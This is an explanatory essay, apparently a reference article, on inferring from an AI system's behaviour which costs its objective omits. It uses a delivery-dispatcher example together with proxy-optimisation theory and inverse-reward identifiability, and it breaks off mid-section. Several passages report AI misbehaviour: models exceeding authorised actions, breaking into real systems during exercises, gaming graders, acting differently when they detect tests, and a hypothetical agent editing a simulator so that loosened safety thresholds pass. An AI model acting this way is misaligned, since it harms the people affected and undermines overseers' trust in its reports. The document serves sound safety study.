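# Inferring from behaviour which costs an AI system's objective leaves out

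## What it means for an objective to leave out a cost

An AI system's objective is the measure by which it ranks possible actions, such as minutes saved, clicks won or tests passed. Any such measure covers only part of what people care about, and it may leave out a real cost, such as damage along the way, harm that arrives months later or delays for strangers. Outsiders usually cannot read a trained system's objective directly, but they can watch what the system does and try to work out which costs have no effect on its choices. The methods come partly from AI safety research and partly from economics, where researchers have long estimated what people value from what they choose.

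Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) give an early example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. An objective that covers one aspect of the room "may implicitly express indifference" to the rest, in which case the robot would break the vase for even a tiny gain on the task. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but rooms also contain electrical sockets and painted walls, and nobody can list in advance everything the robot could damage.

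Other gaps arise because some things are hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine the designers of a content feed who care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. This objective is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of what people want. In the general model, people care about L attributes of the world, but the objective includes only J of them, where J < L. Limited resources force trade-offs among all the attributes, so improving those in the objective tends to worsen the others.

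### The delivery dispatcher

A delivery company might use software to pick its vans' routes each morning, scoring them by the number of minutes saved against a standard schedule. This score leaves out three costs. Vans that cut through a residential street make noise and block driveways. This is a side effect, a change to the surroundings that is neither part of the task nor needed for it. Tight rounds wear drivers out over several months, which is a long-term effect because the harm arrives after the period the score covers. Vans that stop in a busy lane slow everybody behind them. This is a network effect, used here to mean a cost or benefit that one decision passes to other people through a shared system such as roads, a market or a feed.

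With all three costs counted, the value of a plan *a* is

U(a) = T(a) − w₁·S(a) − w₂·L(a) − w₃·N(a)

where T is the value of the task itself (minutes saved), S the disturbance on the street, L the wear on drivers and N the delay to other traffic. Each of the four is an objective term. Each w is a weight: the number of saved minutes that the dispatcher gives up to avoid one unit of that cost. An omitted term is a cost that matters to people and has a weight of zero in the system's choices.

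Suppose the software has two plans for a morning. The bypass plan saves 40 minutes and sends no vans down the street; the street plan saves 46 minutes and sends 12 vans. If w₁ is zero, the street plan scores higher, 46 to 40. It still scores higher at a weight of 0.2 minutes per van, 43.6 to 40, but at a weight of 1 it scores lower, 34 to 40. The plans tie at half a minute per van, which is the 6 extra minutes divided by the 12 vans. So an observer who sees the software pick the street plan, and who can trust it to pick the plan that scores highest, learns that w₁ is at most one half, but not whether it is 0.2 or zero.

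Some researchers build weights of this kind into a system on purpose. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) take the expected gains and losses of others, multiply them by "caring" coefficients, and add them to a learning system's own reward. When the coefficient on others is zero, the system has only its original reward and takes no account of its effect on anyone else. One of their examples is close to a network effect. In a simulated workshop, an agent takes a tool from the shed and keeps it for a whole shift, long after finishing with it, while the others wait.

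Not every side effect is a cost, though. Amodei and colleagues treat avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, which are harms to people outside the decision, and they add that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. A café owner on the residential street, for example, may welcome the drivers. The S in the formula therefore has to measure what the residents mind, or the observer will estimate the wrong weight.

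### From an objective to a choice

A policy is a system's rule for choosing an action in each situation. A reward function gives a number to each situation or action. Engineers use reward functions to train policies, and observers use them to describe existing policies.

A long-term cost can drop out of a system's choices because of its delay as well as its weight. Today's route has consequences tomorrow, so the value of an action includes later rewards. A discount factor (usually written γ) shrinks those rewards by multiplying them once for each period of delay. Suppose exhaustion shows up 90 days after the rounds that caused it. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, the cost still counts for about 40% of its full size. With 0.9, it counts for less than 0.01%. If the score covers only one day at a time, the cost counts for nothing, whatever its weight w₂.

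Real systems do not always take the option with the highest value. Researchers commonly allow for this with a noisy choice rule, in which the probability of an option rises with the exponential of its value:

P(a) = exp(β·U(a)) / Σ exp(β·U(b))

The sum runs over every available option *b*, and β sets how closely choices follow value. Choices are random at β = 0 and become optimal as β grows without limit, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains. When the system makes a series of choices, U(a) becomes the highest discounted total reward it could still reach after taking *a*, as in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024). Inverse reinforcement learning applies the rule in reverse, starting from observed choices and inferring a reward function that would account for them.

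Noise makes small weights harder to detect. If β is 0.5 per minute in the dispatcher's two-plan morning, the dispatcher has a 95% chance of choosing the street plan when w₁ is zero and an 86% chance when w₁ is 0.2. Over twelve mornings, that comes to an average of between 11 and 12 street plans in the first case and about 10 in the second, and twelve mornings is too short a record to tell the two dispatchers apart. A weight of 1 would be clear within days, because the chance of choosing the street plan would be only 5%.

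*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the rule from the idea that a chooser settles for a result that is good enough on average, with nothing further assumed about how it chooses. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) ties the rule more closely to language models. It shows that the step at which a model picks its next token (a word or fragment of a word) has exactly the form of the multinomial logit, a standard economic model of choice, with the model's temperature setting as the scale of the noise. That result covers a single pick, such as "A" or "B" from a menu. For an agent that makes many picks, such as one planning a delivery round over fifty steps, the rule is still an assumption. β is also hard to interpret without a fixed unit of value. Here the unit is minutes, whereas *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which applies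 the rule to decisions by language models, sets the best consequence to 1 and the worst to 0.

*LESS is More* (2020) describes a flaw in the rule, the duplicates problem, that matters when inferring weights from choices. If the bypass plan and the street plan have equal value, the rule gives each a probability of one half. If we add a second bypass plan that differs by a single turning, each plan gets one third, so the bypass now has a total probability of two thirds even though its value hasn't changed. Suppose a real dispatcher treats the two bypass plans as one and still splits its mornings evenly between the bypass and the street. An observer who applies the rule to all three plans will wrongly infer that the dispatcher prefers the street.

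### Three things that people call "objective"

"Objective" can refer to what the designers intended, to the reward that drives training, or to the objective that best describes the trained system's choices. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, make nearly the same distinctions for a robot that carries a mug. Their "ideal specification" is what the designer wants, which is for the mug to reach its new place on time with nothing broken. The "design specification" is the formula the designer writes, perhaps with a penalty for slowness and an incentive to keep clear of other objects. The "revealed specification" is what the robot does. In the dispatcher's case, the company wanted quick deliveries and neighbours who do not complain, and the training reward was based on minutes saved. An observer has to use the routes to estimate which objective best describes the dispatcher's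 choices.

The reward used in training routinely differs from what developers intend. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that for language models, a reward that exactly captures the intended objective is often hard to specify, so developers train on a proxy, such as a second model trained to predict human preferences.

A trained system's objective can differ from its training reward, because training favours policies that score well and several different policies may score equally well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a video-game agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. They study language models that aim to satisfy the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, such a model behaves exactly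 like one that pursues the intended goal. To distinguish the two, the team trained copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards. The model was a late checkpoint (a saved stage of training) of OpenAI's o3, from a run without safety training. It broke an explicit promise to finish its task 87% of the time when the documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when they claimed that it rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The weight that the late checkpoint gave to honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewards.

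So a cost missing from the training reward can still have weight in the trained system. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* simulates a learner with two ways of doing a task that earn the same reward, and training can amplify whichever way the learner favoured at the start. A dispatcher that began with a habit of avoiding the residential street could keep or strengthen that habit on mornings when both plans save the same number of minutes. Its routes would look as if they were chosen to spare the residents, even though the reward function contained nothing about the street.

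Behaviour is direct evidence only of the objective that best describes a system's choices, and that summary need not match anything inside the software. A dispatcher that always follows the shortest line on the map acts as if disturbance had no weight, though it never compares minutes with disturbance. A dispatcher whose code penalises disturbance only above 20 vans a morning also acts as if disturbance had no weight on mornings with 12 vans, even though its objective includes that cost. The claim that a cost is absent from a system's objective is about how the system works, so it needs more evidence than the claim that the system acts as if the cost had no weight, which is only about a range of observed choices.

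### Other reasons for the same harm

Suppose that vans have gone down the residential street every morning for a month. At least six explanations fit:

- Disturbance has zero weight, and the street plan would win for a single saved second.
- Disturbance has a small weight, which the saved minutes outbid each time.
- The dispatcher failed to foresee the effect, perhaps because its map does not mark the street as residential.
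- No better action was available. Roadworks may have closed the bypass.
- The dispatcher misread its permission, and took an instruction to use any road on one busy day as standing consent.
- The month was a trial, and the dispatcher behaves differently when it registers that it is under test.

Amodei and colleagues distinguish failures of foresight from wrong objectives. A system may have the correct objective and still do harm because its training data were poor or its model of the world was too crude. To rule out the possibility that the bypass was closed, an observer needs a record of the options the system turned down, which a log of harms does not contain. Tests that change one feature of the situation at a time can separate several of the six explanations.

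Current language-model agents often misread what they have permission to do. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets, and checked every change they made against a list of what the user had authorised. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% also made an unauthorised change. The problem was worst when the request was ambiguous. The models acted without asking in 38.8% of those runs, despite an instruction to ask. Many also treated permission for one limited change as permission to update linked records or notify more people. An agent that makes these mistakes may give weight to other people's interests but be wrong about what the user has allowed.

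*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. It also compared matched tasks in which the unauthorised step did or did not directly harm safety or privacy. The rates were similar, but in all eight listed comparisons the rate was 0.5 to 6.5 percentage points lower when the step was harmful, which looks more like the agents giving harm a small weight than ignoring it.

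A case from September 2026 shows how hard these explanations are to tell apart. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reassessed incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security exercises. It had first attributed the incidents to a false belief, because the prompts described a simulation and the models kept writing that they were in one. It then reran the models from points within the original records, with the evidence edited. One model continued when the signs of a real target became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reading of the evidence and to recklessness in pursuit of the task. The model that eventually stopped seems unlikely to have given outside harm a weight of exactly zero. A different model had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise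 covered it. It went ahead much less often when given added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, as one would expect if misread permission was a large part of the cause.

Behaving differently under test is the most awkward of the six, because it undermines the evidence for the other five. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warns in its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that if a model recognises an evaluation and acts on that, its behaviour there may not reflect its behaviour in deployment. OpenAI reports that such awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural evaluations. The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it suspects a test, and *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which explicit reasoning about being in an evaluation reduced covert actions, while removing that reasoning could increase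 them. But a model can also behave worse when it suspects a test. When Anthropic rebuilt one of its incidents as a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, always after stating that the environment was simulated.

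## What an omitted cost does to behaviour

From a single choice between two plans, an observer can put an upper limit on the weight that the delivery dispatcher gives to disturbance, but cannot tell whether that weight is small or zero. The observer learns more when the size of the cost changes and the dispatcher can adjust its behaviour by small amounts. A signature is a pattern of behaviour that we would expect if the objective omits a term, but not if the objective gives it weight. Short calculations yield three signatures.

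### Three signatures

Let the dispatcher send x vans down the residential street. Together they save 10x − x²/2 minutes, so each extra van saves less than the one before. Each van causes c units of disturbance, and the dispatcher gives up w minutes to avoid one unit. It picks the x that maximises

10x − x²/2 − w·c·x

The slope of this expression is 10 − x − wc, which reaches zero at

x = 10 − wc

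Fractions of a van are averages over several mornings. Suppose the school holidays begin, children play in the street, and c rises from 1 to 4. With a weight of 0.5, the dispatcher cuts its vans from 9.5 to 8. With a weight of zero, it sends 10 both before and after. This lack of response to a rising cost is the most direct sign that the objective omits that cost. According to the formula, x falls by w for each unit that c rises if nothing else about the morning changes.

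A dispatcher whose objective omits a cost also won't give up even a little time to avoid it. Nine vans save 49.5 minutes and ten save 50, so holding one van back loses half a minute. When c is 4, holding it back also spares the street 4 units of disturbance, and a dispatcher whose weight on disturbance is above 0.125 would do so. If the dispatcher refuses to give up even a tenth of a minute to avoid the same 4 units, its weight is at most 0.025. Refusals to give up still smaller amounts of time lower this limit further, but never to zero. Testing whether the dispatcher avoids disturbance when doing so loses no time doesn't show whether the weight is zero either, because a dispatcher with no weight on disturbance is then indifferent and may spare the street by chance.

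The last signature is a drift to extreme values, which appears when the neglected quantity competes with the rewarded one for a scarce resource. Suppose a dispatcher splits 20 spare minutes of a driver's shift between d minutes of deliveries and r minutes of rest. It scores the split as √d + w√r, where w is the weight on rest, so the best split has r = w²d. A weight of 0.5 gives the driver 4 minutes of rest, and a weight of zero gives none. More generally, Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system whose objective covers only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

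*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives an extreme example from a traffic simulation in which software controls some of the cars joining a highway from a ramp. The designers want short commutes but reward the average velocity of all cars. The software stops its car on the ramp permanently, so highway traffic never slows down to let it in. The stopped car lowers the average velocity by the same amount however long it waits, while commute times on the ramp grow without limit.

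### When continued optimisation keeps making things worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a theorem about this drift. In their model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. Human utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and rises with every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses up some of a shared resource. Each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy covers only J of the attributes and rises with each of those. The system moves the world through possible states until the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

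If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, lowering it slightly would free some of the resource without changing the proxy. Using that resource to increase a rewarded attribute would then raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

Their content feed is an example of this swap. Its utility is the sum of four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the two rewarded attributes, revenue and engagement quality, start at 1 and the two omitted ones, diversity and well-being, start at 7, so utility is 16. As the system shifts resources evenly from the omitted pair to the rewarded pair, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when the rewarded pair reach 7.07 and the omitted pair reach zero. Someone who measured utility only up to the peak would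 see the feed improving.

The loss in that example is finite. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns unlimited losses. Its condition is that, ignoring the floors, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are at least as good as u is compact (closed and bounded) for every level of utility u. Roughly, this means that a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than u. The condition holds if and only if, for any u, any proxy of this kind and any omitted attribute, there is a floor on that attribute low enough that full optimisation leaves utility at u or below.

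Compactness follows, for example, when three conditions hold. First, utility and resource use are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute. Second, as an attribute grows, the utility gained per unit of resource falls towards zero without ever rising. Third, each further unit of any attribute uses at least some fixed amount of the resource.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines when maximising a proxy does harm, and gives a smaller example with two attributes, x and y. Utility is x + y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy rewards only x. If y cannot go below 0, full optimisation sets x to about 4.25 and y to 0. Lowering the floor on y to −10 raises x only to about 4.32, while y falls to −10 and utility falls to about −5.7. The system gives up ten units of y to gain less than a tenth of a unit of x, and an even lower floor would make this trade worse.

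Each assumption matters, and an observer who expects the drift should check that it holds:

- The omitted attribute has to use the shared resource. A dispatcher with no weight on the street's trees will leave them standing if felling them saves no minutes.
- The floor has to be low enough. In Neth's example with a floor of zero, a world that starts at x = y = 2 has a utility of 4 and ends at 4.25, so people gain. A world that starts at x = y = 3 falls from 6 to 4.25.
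- Compactness has to hold. Neth gives a case where it fails: utility is x + 2y, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y. Here the system can push x down as far as it likes, and every unit it moves into y makes people better off.
- The optimisation has to run to its end. The theorems describe where the process finishes, and they give no rate at which utility falls on the way.
- The proxy has to stay fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people who keep revising it can secure steady gains, if the system wastes nothing, moves slowly between revisions, and always receives the attributes that matter most at that moment. Holding the omitted attributes constant also removes the loss. A company that retunes its feed every few weeks might therefore prevent the drift with an objective that is incomplete at every moment.

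Neth also objects that compactness excludes any utility function with a worst possible value. If we squash x + y into a range between 0 and 1, the condition fails, yet the system still ends up in the same corner. Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Full optimisation then leaves people worse off than when they started. This condition is easier to apply to a real case because it only requires judging, say, whether a delivery service whose drivers never rest could be better than the present one.

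But an objective that includes every cost can also produce an extreme outcome, so an extreme outcome does not prove an omission. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) extends the model to objectives that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. In its restaurant example, an agent has a fixed budget and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. For some objectives that increase with both, the best plan is still to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. The same can happen in the driver's shift. If the score were d + 0.5r, without the square roots, the dispatcher would give all 20 minutes to deliveries even though rest has a weight of one half.

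### The lava example

An omission can also have no effect on behaviour. On a street where nobody lives, c is zero, so x = 10 − wc is 10 whatever the weight w, and a year of records from that street would contain no information about w.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this problem in a simulated world. A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The robot's reward is a weighted sum of features of its route, such as how many squares of dirt or grass it crosses. The training map has no lava, so the lava count is zero on every route, and a reward with a huge penalty for lava produces the same driving as a reward with none. The difference appears only on a new map, where lava lies across the short route to the target and a robot with no lava penalty drives straight through it.

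Their remedy is to have the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. The model assumes that a designer with true weights w* writes a reward w̃ with a probability proportional to

exp(β · E[w*·φ])

where φ is the list of route features, and the average E is over the routes that w̃ produces on the training map. This is the noisy choice rule again, applied to the designer's choice of a reward. Lava adds nothing to φ on the training map, so the robot learns nothing about its weight and stays uncertain. It then plans for the worst case among the rewards that remain plausible, and goes round.

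In the experiments, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. Robots that used this inference entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. The inference also helped when the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements for each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier trained only on the safe terrains. The classifier could easily mistake lava for the target, which misled the literal robots. The other robots did worse because their inference assumed a reward that was linear in the raw measurements, but the routes it had to explain were planned using the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of those measurements.

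Such a robot detours because it is cautious about anything unfamiliar, but an observer could mistake this for a weight on lava in its objective. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives figures for a similar case, a grid with one square of unknown reward. A planner that uses the average estimate values the route through the square at 8.0 and the way round at 5.2, so it cuts through. A planner with the same information that subtracts two standard deviations for uncertainty values the route through the square at 2.7, so it goes round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a cautious robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. An observer could therefore test for caution by adding unfamiliar but harmless terrain and checking whether the robot still goes round.

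### Missing and misleading signatures

The van formula shows how easily other causes can produce the same behaviour as a weight or hide its effect. The table shows how many vans each of five dispatchers sends. In the last column, every van saves two minutes more than before.

| Dispatcher | c = 1 | c = 4 | c = 4, higher savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight on disturbance | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Weight of 0.5 | 9.5 | 8 | 10 |
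| No weight, but disturbance slows the vans | 9.5 | 8 | 10 |
| Weight of 0.5, but savings rise with disturbance | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| No weight, with a limit of 8 vans | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The third dispatcher's objective includes only time. Children in the street slow its vans, and each unit of disturbance reduces the time a van saves by half a minute. Its choices therefore match those of the dispatcher with a weight of 0.5 in every column. The fourth dispatcher's objective does include disturbance, but disturbance is highest on the days when the shortcut saves the most time, and the two effects cancel. More records of the same kind would not help in either case, because the observer needs to see disturbance change while the time savings stay the same.

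Costs and rewards also move together in less artificial settings. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents to play a game in which a plane flies along a river and scores points for destroying enemies. They rewarded the agents for staying alive and for shooting as little as possible, but not directly for scoring points. Larger networks shot less, but they survived longer and collected points by passing checkpoints, so their scores held up.

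Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built the opposite case, in which two sensors' readings match in training but not at test. The sensors agree about every square of the training map, so an observer cannot tell which one the robot's reward depends on. On the test map, one sensor reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target.

Weak optimisation also hides omissions. Pan and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on the merging problem, again with average velocity as the reward. Small networks let their car join the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Large ones stopped it on the ramp, so the small networks' merging was no sign that the reward counted waiting time. In a simulated epidemic, the team left the political cost of restrictions out of the reward, and the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see much reason for them. Of nine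 flawed rewards, five led to worse results by the designers' own measure, and in four of those the results worsened abruptly at some network size. Good behaviour from one model is therefore poor evidence that a more capable model trained on the same reward will behave well.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a coding agent for a power grid, scored on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. A very capable agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. An incompetent agent would struggle to get a single change accepted. They also prove that, under a mild condition, gently optimising some proxy can give better results than the best uninformed policy, even when the proxy carries very little information about what people want. We should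 therefore expect some seriously incomplete objectives to produce good results when the agent's capability is low.

The last dispatcher in the table has a limit of 8 vans instead of a weight. When c is 4, this limit gives the same choice as a weight of 0.5. At the limit, one more van would save 10 − 8 = 2 minutes, and the weighted dispatcher also charges itself 0.5 × 4 = 2 minutes for each van. The match reflects a general principle, which Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain in *Position*. In convex problems, where the trade-off curve has no dents, the best choice under a constraint is also a best choice under some fixed penalty. That penalty is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which is what a slightly looser limit would be worth. An observer cannot tell the rule from the weight on a single morning, but can do so when either the savings or the disturbance changes,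 because the limit stays at 8. An observer who varied only the disturbance would see no response and might conclude that nobody had taken the residents into account, even though the company had done so by setting the limit.

When a problem is not convex, a constraint can produce choices that no fixed weight would. Ramirez and colleagues minimise cos x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε for some ε between 0 and 1. The solution is arcsin ε, which is inside the range. A fixed penalty on sin x, whatever its size, leads to one end of the range or the other. A system that holds a steady middle level in a problem like this is more likely to be following a limit than responding to a fixed penalty.

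Engineers can also let the weight on a cost change during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this weight, called the multiplier, as "a learned price of constraint violation". It rises while the cost is over budget and can fall once the system keeps safely within budget. How strongly training penalises a harm therefore depends on the budget as well as on the harm, and a weight estimated from the system's choices in one setting may be wrong in another.

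A limit may even be enforced outside the policy. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026) compares three ways to handle a comfort requirement in a building's heating and cooling. Two put it in the reward, one as a fixed penalty and the other with a multiplier that adapts during training. The third keeps the fixed-penalty reward but also corrects each action, before it takes effect, to one that a model predicts will meet the requirement. With such a filter, a policy that gave comfort no weight at all could still keep the rooms comfortable. An observer could detect the omission only from a log of the actions the policy proposed before correction.

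## What behaviour alone cannot settle

Even if an observer knew the exact probability of each action the dispatcher could take in every situation it could face, many different reward functions would still fit its behaviour. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it, and a reward function is generally not identifiable from behaviour.

Some of this ambiguity is trivial. If the observer assumes only that the dispatcher always takes a best action, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. A reward of one point for whatever the dispatcher does, and zero for anything else, fits just as well. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) mention both cases in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. The noisy choice rule excludes the zero reward, because under that rule it would make the dispatcher choose at random.

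Rescaling the objective is harmless too. Scoring in seconds instead of minutes multiplies every term by 60 and changes no route. Adding a fixed bonus for every day also changes no route, provided the dispatcher cannot alter the number of days. Neither change affects the search for an omitted cost, because a weight is a ratio between two terms, and a weight of zero stays zero in any units.

### Two reward functions and a broken wall

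A more serious ambiguity can hide or invent a penalty for damage. Suppose a van can save 6 minutes by squeezing through a gap beside a garden, which knocks down the garden wall. The rubble then blocks the gap. On later days the dispatcher can leave the wall in ruins, or spend 8 minutes of a driver's time rebuilding it, which reopens the gap. The daily discount factor is 0.9. Here are two reward functions, in minutes:

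| Situation and action | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Wall standing, go round | 0 | 0 |
| Wall standing, take the shortcut | 6 | −12 |
| Wall broken, leave it | 0 | 2 |
| Wall broken, rebuild it | −8 | 12 |

Reward A depends only on time. Reward B also seems to penalise damage heavily, since knocking the wall down lowers the reward by the equivalent of 12 minutes and rebuilding it raises the reward by the same amount. Yet both produce the same policy, which is to knock the wall down on the first day and never rebuild it.

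Under A, the shortcut is worth 6 minutes if the dispatcher takes it today and 5.4 if it waits until tomorrow. Under B, the shortcut loses 12 minutes today but gains 2 minutes on every later day. Those gains are worth 20 minutes valued from tomorrow, or 18 valued from today, so the total is also 6 minutes, or 5.4 after a day's delay. Once the wall is down, leaving it down is worth 2.6 minutes more than rebuilding it under either reward. Because these differences in value are the same under A and B, even a dispatcher that chooses noisily would behave identically under both.

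The recipe for turning A into B is potential shaping. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state of the world, and set

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. Here Φ is −20 when the wall is broken and 0 when it stands. Over a run of days the extra terms cancel: each day adds γΦ(s′), and the next day subtracts the same amount once we discount it. Only −Φ of the starting state is left, and no action can change that.

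With either reward function, the dispatcher acts as if damage had no weight, and we can establish this from the log. But we cannot tell from the log whether the reward function omits a penalty for damage, because A has no such penalty and B does.

### Which reward functions look alike

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for such cases. The method starts with a function that maps a reward function to the data an observer would see. When the data are a policy, this function is a behavioural model, which contains the observer's assumptions about how the system chooses, how it discounts the future and how its actions change the world. If two reward functions lead to the same policy under the model, the observer cannot tell them apart, however much behaviour they see. The reward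 function is then only partially identifiable, which means the data can narrow it down only to a set of reward functions.

We can answer a question from behaviour alone only if the answer is the same under every reward function in the group. Rewards A and B lead to the same prediction about whether the dispatcher will knock the wall down tomorrow, but only one of them penalises broken walls, so behaviour alone cannot show whether the dispatcher's reward does.

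If a system is noisily rational with a known β and discount factor, two changes to its reward do not affect its behaviour. One is potential shaping. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose taking a shortcut cracks a wall one time in ten. A 10-minute penalty for each crack averages 1 minute per trip, the same as a flat 1-minute penalty for using the shortcut. Both penalties lead to the same behaviour, so an observer cannot tell whether the dispatcher is avoiding the cracks or the shortcut itself unless the odds of a crack change.

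A system that always takes a best action reveals less about its reward than one that sometimes makes mistakes. Its behaviour can't reveal a change to the reward that leaves the best actions in every state the same. An optimal dispatcher leaves the wall in ruins whether rebuilding takes 8 minutes or 800. A noisy dispatcher would occasionally rebuild if it took 8 minutes and almost never if it took 800, so the frequency of its mistakes shows how much it values the alternatives.

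Real logs also cover only the states a system visits. If an optimal dispatcher never breaks a wall, we can infer almost nothing from its routes about the rewards it attaches to broken walls. Skalse and colleagues show that we can rule out only rewards that would make breaking a wall the better choice. The lava problem, in which a robot's training map contained no lava, is one case of this.

### How a second discount factor helps

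Cao and colleagues show how an observer can remove much of this ambiguity. They study an agent with entropy regularisation, meaning that it maximises its reward plus a bonus, scaled by a number λ, for keeping its choices random. This agent follows a noisy choice rule with λ in place of 1/β.

Their first theorem describes every reward that fits a given policy π. Choose any function v that gives a value to each state. Then

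f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)]

is a reward under which the agent follows π and each state is worth v(s). The average E is over the states that the action may lead to. Since v can be anything, behaviour says nothing about how much the states are worth. Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, the reward has n·k entries, but the policy supplies only n·(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n entries undetermined. The wall example has four entries and two independent probabilities.

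In a second theorem, the observer sees two agents that have the same reward but different discount factors, or that act in environments with different dynamics. If the two situations differ enough, the reward is identifiable up to an added constant, or else no single reward fits both agents. To state what "enough" means, let w and w̃ be any two functions of the state, and mark the second agent's discount factor and average with a tilde. The condition is that the equation

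w(s) − γ·E[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃·Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

can hold for every state and action only if w or w̃ is constant. Otherwise, a change in the values of the states could go unnoticed in both sets of data.

Discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 meet this condition in the wall example. At 0.5, a dispatcher with reward A still takes the shortcut and leaves the wall broken. With reward B, it now goes round, and it rebuilds any broken wall it finds. The 2 minutes a day that made up for the damage are worth only 4 minutes in total at 0.5, compared with 20 at 0.9.

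Observing behaviour under varied conditions helps because an action's value is the sum of its immediate reward and the value of the situation it leads to. An observer can infer only this sum from a single policy. A new discount factor or new dynamics changes the second part but not the first, so the observer can then work out each.

The theorem is hard to apply in practice because the observer must know both discount factors, the dynamics and λ, and a company rarely runs two copies of a system that differ only in their discount factors. If the two situations are almost alike, as with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, small errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the inferred reward. A known deadline can sometimes replace the second discount factor. Cao and colleagues prove that the changes in an agent's behaviour as the deadline approaches determine its reward up to a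 constant, provided the reward stays the same over time and the agent can reach enough of its environment in enough different ways. On the last day only the immediate reward matters, so dispatcher A would take the shortcut to save 6 minutes and dispatcher B would go round to avoid the charge of 12.

Suppose the environment changes because a neighbour starts rebuilding the wall every night at no cost to the company. Reward A now favours the shortcut every day, while reward B subtracts 12 minutes each time and never adds them back, so the two dispatchers behave differently. But this assumes, as Cao and colleagues do, that the reward depends only on the situation and the action. If it can also depend on the outcome, any reward for taking the shortcut and finding the wall standing the next day fits the old data, because they contain no such case.

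Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. For any two environments, we can choose any average rewards in the second wherever its dynamics differ from the first's, and some reward function will have those averages while fitting all the behaviour in the first. This does not contradict Cao and colleagues, who use behaviour from both environments. But an auditor who has watched a system in only one environment has no guarantee about its reward in another.

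### When the observer's model of the agent is wrong

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the system chooses. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask what happens when the observer is slightly wrong about this.

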